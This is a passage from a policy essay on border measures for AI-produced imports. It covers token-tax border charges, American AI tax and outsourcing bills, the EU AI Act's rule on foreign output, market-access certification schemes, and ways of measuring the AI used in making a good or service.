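To close the gap, the government has to impose a charge on the accounts when a home client buys them, set at 10% of the cost of the tokens used to prepare them. The client is the obvious taxpayer, as the importer is for steel, because the home tax authority has little power over the foreign office. Governments do collect value-added tax (VAT) from foreign online sellers, but they calculate it from the price the customer pays. For the token charge, the client would need to find out from its supplier how many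 tokens the work used, or accept a default value.

Any exemption in the home tax has to apply to imports too. Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI companies above a revenue threshold. A bookkeeper in the home country who rented a model from a small developer would therefore pay no AI tax, and it would be hard to justify charging the client of a foreign bookkeeper who rented the same model.

Some offices won't have a token bill because the firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet cover this, and they suggest research into registering and monitoring advanced chips. A home government could hardly track chips in another country without that country's help.

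### Two American bills

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044, 2026) would tax AI companies to pay for public jobs. Representative Greg Casar introduced it with two colleagues on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. PRIA's unofficial summary, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists no votes on the bill. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

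Under PRIA, a company would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. These rates would rise when unemployment exceeded 5%, as measured by U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work. A border charge that matched this tax would rise and fall with American unemployment, so a foreign supplier could face a higher charge in the middle of a contract.

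Casar explains in an interview extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax* why the tax is calculated in two ways. A company might redefine a token to lower its tax, but it would still owe the percentage of its revenue. If a company sells all its tokens at market value, the revenue amount is always larger, because the rate is 3% on revenue and 2% on tokens. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the taxed revenue, for instance because the company gives many away. For most paid services, the "token tax" would therefore be a 3% tax on revenue.

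The bill also covers self-hosting. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That test would be hard to apply abroad, because a new foreign office that never employed junior bookkeepers could argue that it hadn't reduced its workforce costs.

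The tax's treatment of foreign sellers is less clear. PRIA describes the taxpayers as companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models, and Casar's office calls them big AI companies. Neither summary mentions where the company has to be located. If foreign developers are exempt, American users have a tax incentive to rent foreign models. If they aren't, directly imported AI bears the same tax as American AI.

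Either way, the bookkeeping office would probably owe nothing, because it sells accounts, not access to a model. It might still bear some of the tax indirectly. The summaries don't limit the tax to tokens sold to American customers, so an American developer might also owe it on exports and raise its prices abroad. A foreign office would then pay more to rent an American model, but not a Chinese one.

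The *HIRE Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Bernie Moreno of Ohio, would tax payments instead. An American business that pays a foreign person for services would owe 25% of the payment if the services benefit consumers in the United States, directly or indirectly. If only some of the work benefits American consumers, only that share of the payment would be taxed. The bill doesn't define "consumers", so the Treasury's interpretation would determine whether a company that buys bookkeeping for itself counts as one. Accounting Today expects the bill to affect accounting firms that send work offshore.

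Under the bill, an American client would pay €125,000 for the €100,000 contract, including the tax, and could not deduct any of this from its taxable profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, that costs the client as much as a deductible payment of about €158,000 to an American bookkeeper. The American bookkeeper could therefore charge about 58% more than the foreign one without costing the client more.

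The tax would be fairly easy to collect, because the taxpayer is in the country and has an invoice. The Treasury could require company officers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what their companies' foreign payments are for. The penalty for paying late would rise from 0.5% a month to 50%, without the usual cap.

The HIRE Act has no test for AI. A foreign office's client would owe the full 25% even if people did all the bookkeeping, while an American office that handed everything to AI would owe nothing. The Act also gives no credit for foreign tax. A column in Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) called the bill "functionally a service-sector tariff". That seems right, because a border adjustment requires an equivalent domestic tax, and American bookkeepers would pay none.

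An attempt to pass the HIRE Act by unanimous consent in the Senate failed, as the law firm McDermott reported in *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025). The bill would have applied to payments from 1 January 2026, but it had not become law by then. It too lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Setting the rate

Most proposed AI tax rates are low. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 3% of revenue from model use. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its tokens. Such rates add little to the price of the bookkeeping contract, because AI makes up only a tenth of it. The table applies rates from the various proposals to the contract as import charges.

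| What the charge applies to | Rate | Charge on the €100,000 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of the tokens | 2%, from H.R. 10044 | €200 |
| Developer's AI revenue | 3%, from H.R. 10044 | €300 |
| Token bill | 10%, the example in Irwin and colleagues | €1,000 |
| Whole payment to the foreign supplier | 25%, from the HIRE Act | €25,000, before the lost deduction |

If home bookkeepers pay a 10% token tax, a charge of €1,000 exactly offsets their disadvantage. Suppose instead that home firms must have people review the accounts, at a cost of €15,000 on a contract of this size. The same €1,000 charge would offset one fifteenth of their disadvantage. A rate of 150% would offset all of it, but only half if token prices then halved. And since home firms would pay no token tax, the charge would have no domestic counterpart, whatever its rate.

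A tax has an exact border equivalent because it leaves home firms a choice. A home bookkeeping firm can keep using AI as before and pay €1,000, so the tax can't cost it more than that. It will hire people instead only where that is cheaper. A charge at the same rate on the foreign office's tokens therefore removes the advantage the tax gave that office. The government can set the charge using the supplier's token bill and the rate in its own law, without knowing what bookkeepers earn or how firms will adapt.

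Under a prohibition, firms can't pay to keep using AI. If the law bans AI drafting, a home firm loses what it spends on people minus what it saves on tokens. If a firm would have to spend €60,000 on people to do the work that €10,000 of tokens does, the ban costs it €50,000, though that amount doesn't appear in any law or invoice. A firm with simpler clients might lose only €20,000. An import charge of €50,000 would overprotect the second firm, while a charge of €20,000 would greatly underprotect the first.

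Even a perfectly calculated charge would let AI-drafted accounts in, so a ban needs a market-access condition at the border, as does the duty to check.

On the same figures, the token tax would have to be 500% to work like a ban on this contract, because that is the rate at which people become as cheap as AI. A firm that could do the work with people for €30,000 would switch at 200%, so no single rate is equivalent to the ban for every firm.

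### Credit for foreign tax and rebates on exports

A charge on the tokens behind an import could follow the same pattern as CBAM's formula:

charge = r × (V − A) − C

Here V is the value of the tokens the supplier used, and r is the home tax rate. A is the value of any tokens home firms may use tax-free for the same work, and C is the token tax already paid abroad. Suppose V is €10,000, the home rate is 10% and there is no tax-free amount. If the office has paid a 4% token tax in its own country, C is €400 and the client owes €600.

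Deciding which foreign taxes belong in C is harder. Suppose the office rents an American model, and the developer owes 3% under a law like H.R. 10044. That is €300 of tax on these tokens, but a different company pays it to a third country and may or may not have passed it on in its price. A simple rule would credit only tax shown on the office's token invoices. This would be unfair to countries that tax developers, but the alternative is to trace the tax through the developer's accounts. Corporate income tax shouldn't count, because home firms pay it on top of the token tax. As with CBAM, the credit should also be net of refunds. Otherwise, a foreign government could collect €400 from its exporters and refund it, and they would still get the credit.

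Home firms that sell abroad have the reverse problem. A home bookkeeper pays €1,000 in token tax on a contract for a foreign client, and a rival in the client's country may pay nothing. A rebate of €1,000 on export would put them on equal terms. The total tax on the contract then depends on what both governments do:

| | Client's country charges imports | Client's country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeeper's country keeps its tax** | Two taxes, unless one government gives a credit | One tax, in the bookkeeper's country |
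| **Bookkeeper's country rebates its tax** | One tax, in the client's country | No tax |

The bottom right-hand case is harmless if the government wants only to protect clients at home. If it wants less AI delegation worldwide, a full rebate refunds the charge that was restraining exporters' AI use. The rebate may still be justified, because without it firms abroad might take the business and use just as much AI untaxed. In the carbon simulation by Campolmi and colleagues, a tariff combined with an export subsidy reduced global emissions considerably more than a tariff alone.

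One compromise is to base the rebate on what an average firm uses. If the average for such a contract is 1.5 billion tokens, every exporter gets €750, and each still saves money by using less AI. But a firm that used only 1 billion tokens would pay €500 in tax and get €750 back, which is an export subsidy. Trade law may forbid that, and it may restrict even a rebate of the exact tax paid when the tax is on an input.

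### The case against taxing AI as an input

Many economists would object to taxing the bookkeepers' tokens at all. They rely on a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* calls one of the most important in the theory of taxation. The result implies that governments should not tax intermediate goods, the things that firms use to make other things. Governments should instead let firms produce as efficiently as possible and redistribute from the output.

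If a firm can do a task for €100 with AI or €105 with a person, a 10% token tax raises the cost of using AI to €110, so the firm hires the person. The task then uses €5 more in resources than necessary, and the government collects no token tax on it. A tax on the finished service could raise money without changing how the firm does the work.

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that when AI is an input, the cost of a token tax can also spread through the whole economy. For example, a furniture maker pays more for accounting and for design software, and it may pass both increases on to shops that pay token tax themselves.

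Irwin and colleagues meet this objection by exempting business use, an approach they adopt from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. But *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* notes that this exemption leaves an ordinary sales tax or VAT on consumer AI services. That is the wrong tax for a government worried about AI in bookkeeping, because it would restrain consumers' use of chatbots but not businesses' use of AI.

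A better reply is that the efficiency argument ignores harm to outsiders. If the €100 AI version does €10 of damage to lenders who rely on faulty accounts, the person, at €105, is the cheaper option for society, and the tax leads the firm to the right choice. Correcting such harm is one of Faivre and Cen's three reasons to tax AI, along with redistribution and paying for oversight. They stress that the tax has to match the particular harm.

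A token tax is a poor way to reduce accounting errors. If an office had a second model check every draft, it might use twice as many tokens, and so pay twice the tax, while making fewer mistakes. The case for a corrective tax is stronger when the harm comes from the amount of AI use itself, as with strain on the electricity supply or, possibly, the loss of jobs.

Another reply is that the tax system already favors machines. Irwin and colleagues argue that governments tax labor much more heavily than capital, so firms have a reason to choose AI even when a person would do the job as cheaply before tax. The Tax Foundation disagrees, noting that firms deduct workers' pay in full, while historically they have had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. That objection doesn't apply to a bookkeeping office that rents its AI, because the office can generally deduct its token bill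 at once, just as it deducts wages. But in most countries it also pays payroll tax on the wages and nothing similar on the tokens. This is a reason for some token tax, though cutting payroll tax would remove the same bias.

Casar instead defends his bill on the grounds that AI sales should grow as AI takes over jobs, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, so the money for public employment would arrive when people needed it. The economist Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes critically, wants governments to consider taxing computation as "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Raising money and slowing automation call for different rates. As Gordon and Patel explain, a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. On the bookkeeping contract, a 10% charge would raise €1,000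 and deter almost nobody, while anything above 500% would raise nothing because people would do the work.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more effectively, since most of the gains from AI are likely to go to capital. According to Thomson Reuters, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also prefers broader reforms to a targeted AI tax, although it agrees that the present system makes automating a task cheaper than hiring someone. They are probably right if the goal is to raise revenue, but a tax on capital income wouldn't give a bookkeeping office any particular reason to use less AI.

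Trade also changes the objection to taxing inputs. If a country taxes the AI tokens its bookkeepers use but leaves imports alone, it distorts how home firms work and gives clients a reason to buy abroad, even from less efficient offices. A border charge removes that reason by extending the original distortion to imports, and every home company that buys foreign accounts then pays for it.

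## Designing a condition of market access

A charge can't replace a duty to check accounts or a ban on AI drafting, so a government with such a rule has to decide which foreign accounts to admit. It can judge them by the model that drafted them, the figures in them, the way the office prepared them, the office itself, or the laws of the country where the office works. That choice determines who has to produce evidence and who loses business if the evidence is missing.

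| Condition attaches to | Requirement for imported accounts | Who has to prove it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | The drafting model passes an accuracy test | The model's developer | No office may use the model for home clients |
| Finished product | The accounts contain no serious errors | The office, or an inspector who takes samples | The client can't use that set |
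| Production process | A qualified person checked each set | The office | The client can't use the unchecked sets |
| Supplier | The office holds a licence | The office | The office loses all its home clients |
| Exporting country | The country has the same duty and enforces it | The foreign government | Every office in the country loses its home clients |

A condition on countries covers thousands of offices with one decision, but it shuts out careful offices along with careless ones. A condition on how an office prepared each set is fairer, but it requires a decision for every client every month.

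### The AI system

The EU's AI Act is the most developed market-access condition for AI systems. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, organisations that use an AI system under their own authority.

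The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, marking exams or scoring borrowers. The provider has to show through an assessment that the system meets requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers to the authorities. An importer that brings in a system under a foreign company's name must confirm that the assessment, the documents and the representative exist. If a system fails to meet the requirements, the authorities can order it off the market, and they can fine most companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

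The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how foreign providers cope with them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Other rules already apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, along with transparency duties for older systems that generate text, images, sound or video.

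A foreign bookkeeping office doesn't place its model on the EU market, so the rules for providers who sell there don't cover it. But Article 2 of the Act also covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 22 explains that a company in the EU might otherwise contract work out to a foreign firm, which would run a high-risk system abroad and send back the results. This is the same leak as in the bookkeeping case. The recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which is narrower than the article and might protect a foreign firm whose work ends up there by chance.

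The scope of this clause depends on what "output" means. The Act doesn't define the term separately, but its definition of an AI system gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs.

The clause seems to apply if an office abroad has a model draft accounts and sends them to a client in Lyon, because the client uses the model's output in France. It is less certain to apply if the model only flags suspicious entries and a bookkeeper then corrects them, because the output is the flags and the bookkeeper uses them abroad.

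It matters where someone uses a design. If a Danish factory buys a chair design that a model generated, it uses AI output in Denmark. If a factory in Vietnam builds the chair from that design and ships it to Denmark, it uses the AI output in Vietnam, and the Danish customer receives only the chair.

A part made by an AI-controlled milling machine is probably not an output under the Act. The AI generates instructions, and the machine carries them out in the foreign factory. The Act's definition mentions outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", so a lawyer could argue that the part embodies the system's decisions. But the Act would then apply to a large share of the world's manufactured goods, and none of the outputs it lists as examples resembles a manufactured part.

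The answer is different for a part that contains AI, such as a sensor that stops a saw when a hand comes near, because its maker is selling an AI system or a product that contains one. Most of the AI Act's own high-risk requirements still wouldn't apply directly, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a group of products that sector-specific law governs, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

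All three answers are provisional. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) leave even what counts as an "AI system" to case-by-case assessment, and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the answers are right, the clause covers embedded AI use in many services but in hardly any goods.

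The Act can apply to a foreign supplier without requiring much of it. Bookkeeping isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so the office that serves the client in Lyon would have to do very little. Credit scoring is on the list, so if a French bank pays a firm in Morocco to score loan applicants with AI, the Moroccan firm will have to assign competent people to oversee the system from 2 December 2027. This is a production-method rule for a service performed abroad, and it comes closer than any other EU AI rule to a duty to check foreign accounts.

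The weakness of the output clause is that nobody in France has to prove the system was checked. The bank isn't an importer under the Act, because it bought scores rather than a system. If the Moroccan firm runs the system under its own authority, the bank probably isn't a deployer either. A foreign provider needs a representative before it makes a high-risk system available in the EU, but a foreign deployer doesn't, so the authorities would have to pursue a firm with no local presence. CBAM avoids this problem by making the importer responsible. A government that copied the output clause should likewise require the domestic buyer to obtain evidence of the check.

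Some developers may comply only for the market that imposes the condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about this. When the EU passed its data protection law, firms rebuilt their data systems and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. One view is that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for European customers. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost too much.

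Each view can be right for some conditions. A developer that improves a bookkeeping model to pass an accuracy test will probably sell the better model to everyone. An office required to check only home clients' accounts has no such reason to check the rest, so it can still comply by reshuffling its checkers.

### The finished product

A government worried about errors could look for them in the imported accounts. If an inspector redid the check on 5% of imported sets, at €40 each, the cost would be €2 per imported set. The office could use as much AI as it liked, provided the results were good. But home firms have to pay for a check on every set, however accurate their software is. If the government accepts results as proof from foreigners, it will struggle to refuse its own bookkeepers the same option, and the duty to check would become a limit on errors. That might be an improvement, but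 it wouldn't help a government that wants to keep people in the work.

Inspecting software is harder than inspecting accounts, and the United States has avoided the problem with cars by restricting who can supply the software. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the import and sale of connected passenger vehicles if their communications or automated-driving software comes from companies with specified ties to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the United States even if they build them there.

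For each model year, the importer or carmaker traces who designed, developed and supplied the code, then files a declaration of conformity. A vehicle that fails can't be imported or sold unless the department authorises it. Some code is exempt, including much open-source software and code written before 17 March 2026 that no company with such ties maintains after that date.

This rule excludes suppliers based on their origin, so a Chinese supplier can't qualify by writing safer code, and the rule doesn't exclude a German supplier whose code has a serious security flaw. That makes sense if the danger is that a foreign government could order a supplier to misuse its access to millions of cars, because no test of today's code can rule out a harmful update next year. The evidence is also simpler, because a carmaker can ask for ownership records.

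An origin rule would suit bookkeeping poorly. It could keep out a model from a rival country, but an office in any other country could still draft accounts with an American or French model and skip the check. The rule would reduce trade with one country and leave the delegation to AI unchanged.

### The production process

As with the bookkeeping duty, tests of the finished product can't show whether a supplier complied with the EU's rule on antimicrobials in livestock. EU farmers may not use antimicrobials to make animals grow faster, or use those that the EU reserves for treating people. Since 3 September 2026, the same limits have applied to animals and animal products from abroad. A drug can clear an animal's body before slaughter, so a beef sample without residues doesn't show whether the farmer used it.

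The EU therefore relies on officials in the exporting country. The country has to be on an EU list, and each consignment needs a certificate in which an official veterinarian attests that the producer followed the limits. If the certificate is missing or false, border inspectors can refuse the consignment. If the country isn't on the list, none of its producers can send the goods covered, so the condition applies to governments as well as farms.

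Meat exporters dealt with official veterinarians before this rule, so the EU could add a paragraph to an existing form. No official certifies exported bookkeeping. Professional accountancy bodies might certify it where they are strong, with a named member signing for each set of accounts. But human review would be harder to verify than a farm's drug purchases, which leave invoices and prescriptions, because a person who glances at a screen for ten seconds and signs leaves the same record as one who works through the figures.

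The United States takes a different approach to the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where it can't rely on local officials. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, presumes that all goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a published list, involve forced labour. These goods can't enter the country unless the importer produces "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary, answers all the customs agency's questions and follows official guidance on tracing supply chains. The presumption doesn't apply if the importer shows that the goods contain nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company. There is no minimum share, so the presumption covers a shirt containing even a little Xinjiang cotton.

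A ban can use a presumption in the same way that a charge uses a default value. The country in the bookkeeping example could presume that imported accounts are unchecked unless the client has a statement from a named, qualified person and a log of the changes that person made.

How fair a market-access condition is depends on what the supplier has to prove. A supplier can document a check that took place, but under a ban on AI drafting it would have to prove that nobody used AI. A folder of handwritten notes wouldn't rule out a chatbot on someone's phone, so honest suppliers would fail along with dishonest ones. Anyone drafting an AI restraint that will apply to imports should therefore prefer duties that leave evidence, such as a review, a signature or a saved earlier draft, to bans that require suppliers to prove something didn't happen.

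The Xinjiang law's presumption also rested on extensive evidence of state labour programmes in one region. A government that presumed that every foreign bookkeeper skips the check would need a comparable reason to believe that most of them do.

### The supplier

Rejecting individual sets of accounts is a weak penalty. Suppose a foreign office charges €60 for a set of accounts and saves €40 whenever it skips the check. If inspectors examine one set in 50, and the office loses only the fee for a set that fails, skipping the check costs it an average of €1.20 per set. If the office would instead lose its licence, and therefore all its clients in the country, a single failure could cost it more than it saved all year. Licensing also gives the authority the office's name and address, and lets the authority ask for a local representative or a deposit before the office starts work.

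Governments can also put the duty on the domestic company that hires the supplier. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025 and that hasn't passed, would do this for customer service. Businesses that serve American customers would have to tell callers where the agent is and whether they are dealing with AI, and transfer them on request to a person in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce the rules. Companies that move call centres abroad would also go on a public list and lose access to some federal grants and loans.

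Part of the enforcement needs no audit, because a customer knows whether the transfer happened. Auditors can check the rest with test calls. This works for AI that deals with the public directly, so it could suit a foreign medical advice line or a claims service. It works less well for documents, because a client can't tell from a set of accounts whether the statement "checked by a qualified person" is true. And a client who knowingly buys unchecked accounts for €30 won't ask for a check, even if a lender later relies on the figures.

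The transfer provision also combines two aims, letting people escape an AI system and protecting American jobs. A person in Manila can serve the first aim as well as one in Ohio. Requiring the person to be in the United States only protects jobs, and it makes it easy for foreign governments to argue that the AI provision is a pretext.

### The exporting country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest proposal for judging countries. An International AI Organization would certify whether a country regulates AI to an agreed minimum standard. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

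A government seeking certification would have to show that its laws meet the standard and that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general models, and they sketch three kinds of licence that a country might need to have in place:

- for developing and deploying models above a threshold of computation, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations
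- for companies that train models on more than a certain amount of computing power
- for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to refuse unlicensed customers

The threshold would need regular revision. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times that much computation to train, based on the figure in a later paper by Haydn Belfield.

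Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies, partly because the most advanced developers have secrets that their governments don't want foreign inspectors to see. Each government would inspect its own companies, and a new international body would inspect the governments. National regulators can also act faster than an international body that refers violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Countries without the staff to regulate AI could ask the new body to monitor their companies.

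The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee air safety, but it can't ground airlines. If a country falls short of the organization's standards, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines. China and the EU have related policies. In shipping, ports can detain or turn away vessels from countries that don't meet international rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

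Their most original idea is to make enforcement the default. Agreements between states often fail because each member hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under their proposal, every member would have to write the import and export bans into its own law or lose its certification. A state that wanted to spare a violator would then have to persuade the others to change the rules. They also cite a 2022 study of international treaties, led by Steven Hoffman, which found that treaties with enforcement through trade or finance are more likely to achieve their aims.

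As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better engines, radar and training must account for much of the improvement in aviation safety. The finance figures show that countries adopted the recommended rules, which is what a threat to market access should achieve. They don't show whether money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues accept is hard to measure.

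The comparison with aviation is weakest at the border. An airport can tell which country oversees an arriving aircraft from its registration and flight plan, but an imported chair doesn't come with a list of the AI models used to design it. Trager and colleagues discuss timber certification, which requires every company that handles the wood to keep records because certified and uncertified planks look the same, and they note that digital goods can have the same problem. They don't work out what such records would look like for all the AI used to produce an ordinary import, and without those records customs officers couldn't enforce the condition.

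It isn't clear which goods the ban would cover. Trager and colleagues describe it in one place as a ban on goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, in another as a rule for "relevant AI products", and in a third as a requirement that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified country. If the United States were certified, a furniture maker in an uncertified country who designs chairs with an American model would pass a test of where the model was trained, but might fail a test of the whole supply chain. The measure could affect a few software products or most of world trade, depending on which description applies.

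Under the training test, a foreign bookkeeping office could use a certified American model, skip the check and sell its accounts freely. A country therefore can't protect a limit on AI delegation simply by joining, though this isn't a flaw in a proposal about dangerous models. Members would have to add the limit to the certification standard, so that a country qualified only if its bookkeepers had to make the same check.

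Trager and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The great powers broadly agree about air safety and about keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but they compete over AI and may treat inspections as a chance to spy. Technical standards could also reveal secrets, for instance if a new computation threshold showed that someone had found a more efficient way to train models. They suggest remedies such as confidentiality rules like those the atomic agency uses for intelligence, and a governing board with places for the leading AI states. They expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem.

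Compulsory enforcement also makes the agreement fragile. Leaving is expensive while all the large markets belong, but if one of them leaves anyway, the other members must cut off trade in AI goods with it or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that a few departures could cause the strict version to collapse.

A country test is also unfair to careful companies in countries with lax regulation. EU data protection law, which has a similar test, offers one answer. Personal data can flow freely to countries whose protection the EU considers adequate. Recognition requires a proposal from the Commission, an opinion from the EU's data protection board, approval by member states and a final decision. Only fifteen countries had qualified by 2024 (Aaronson, 2025, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*). But a company elsewhere can still receive the data if it accepts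 contract terms that the Commission has approved. A bookkeeping office could have a similar route, using its own auditor instead of a certificate from its government.

Trager and colleagues consider a similar arrangement in which countries would make trade depend on direct monitoring of foreign companies. They expect it to be controversial and point out that it could make national certification less attractive. A government has less reason to change its laws if its exporters can qualify without the change.

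India's 2023 data protection law allows data transfers to every country except those the government puts on a restricted list. A government can introduce a restricted list with little disruption and add the worst cases later, whereas a list of approved countries blocks each country until officials approve it. Aaronson warns that either kind of rule can distort trade even when nobody intends it to.

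### What has become of certification

As of December 2026, no International AI Organization exists. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start one and let the trade rules draw in others. The difficulty is finding countries that could pass a demanding test.

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier model developers, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found are in binding law, and only the EU requires model developers to have their models evaluated. If a jurisdiction had to impose this requirement to be certified, the EU would be the only one of the twenty to pass.

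The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found a similar pattern. Most have institutions and strategies but are weaker at evaluating AI, verifying compliance and holding companies to account. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) have reasonably stable arrangements for measures such as reporting incidents and controlling how companies deploy AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on both this report and the 2023 proposal. The 2026 report recommends shared evaluations, joint verification and help for countries with less capacity. Its main recommendations don't include trade bans.

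The export half of the idea is more developed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Because chips are physical goods, this avoids the problem of tracing the AI used to make a product such as a chair. Belfield also notes that many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

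Belfield's case assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and he accepts that it would weaken if developers found ways around that. Even if he is right, the agreement would restrain training models much more than using them day to day. Drafting accounts takes so little computing power that a country could still do it without the newest chips. Its offices could also rent a model that runs elsewhere.

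### Exports that depend on foreign law

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make exports depend on foreign AI law without any international organisation. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws that require the government to approve AI products before their release, give workers a share of the gains from AI and protect them from losing their jobs to it. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or going ahead without local consent, among other conditions.

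Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country that lacks "comparable" statutes or regulations. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage, but only for use in AI data centres or in training and running AI at scale, so office laptops could still be exported.

The export ban is a measure against leakage. Without it, a company that couldn't build a data centre in Virginia could send the same chips to Canada. A charge on imports would do little to prevent this, because the bill restrains the building of data centres, and that would already have moved abroad. The ban wouldn't stop all leakage, since companies abroad could use hardware they already have or buy from suppliers outside American control. The bill also doesn't restrict imports, so those data centres could still serve American customers.

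The main weakness is that the bill doesn't define "comparable". One of the American laws would have to ensure that AI companies share their wealth with the people of the United States. It is unclear whether a Japanese law that shared wealth with the Japanese would count as comparable. Another condition is that new data centres create union jobs with registered apprenticeships, which few foreign laws would match exactly. The summary by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), uses "equivalent" instead, which sounds stricter.

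The timing is also odd, because the export ban would start on the day the bill became law, before the American laws that foreign countries have to match existed. The United States would refuse chips to other countries for lacking rules it also lacked. Even a country that copied the American moratorium word for word would fail the test, which concerns the laws that would end the moratorium.

Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors. The Associated Press judged in March that the legislation was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). It lapses in January with the other pending bills. A later version could delay the export ban until the American laws take effect. It would also need to specify who decides which foreign laws are comparable, and to give a refused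 country the reasons and a way to qualify.

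## Measuring the AI used to make a good or service

A charge on the tokens used to produce an import requires a token count, and a requirement to check foreign accounts needs evidence that someone checked them. The carbon precedent makes this look easier than it is, because carbon is unusually easy to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and the amount emitted can be calculated from the fuel and the process. A truck that burns 1,000 litres of diesel emits about 2.7 tonnes, regardless of what the driver records, and inspectors can detect under-reporting by a steel mill by comparing its reported emissions with its coal deliveries.

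AI use has no such physical check. The number of tokens used to prepare a set of accounts can't be worked out from the accounts themselves, so a false figure can look as plausible as a true one. There is also no agreed unit for measuring AI use.

### Six possible measures

A good measure would track whatever the restraint protects, be hard for a foreign supplier to falsify, and stay stable as models become more efficient. None of the obvious candidates meets all three criteria.

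| Measure | What it tracks | How a supplier could falsify it | Effect of more efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The amount of data a model processes | Leave out an account, or assign tokens to other clients | The count can fall for the same work |
| Computation | Use of chips and electricity | Run some of the work on undeclared machines | Falls for the same work |
| Spending on AI | The base of a percentage tax | Buy through a related company or in a bundle | Falls with prices |
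| Share of tasks done by AI | How much work people have handed over | Redefine the tasks | Little |
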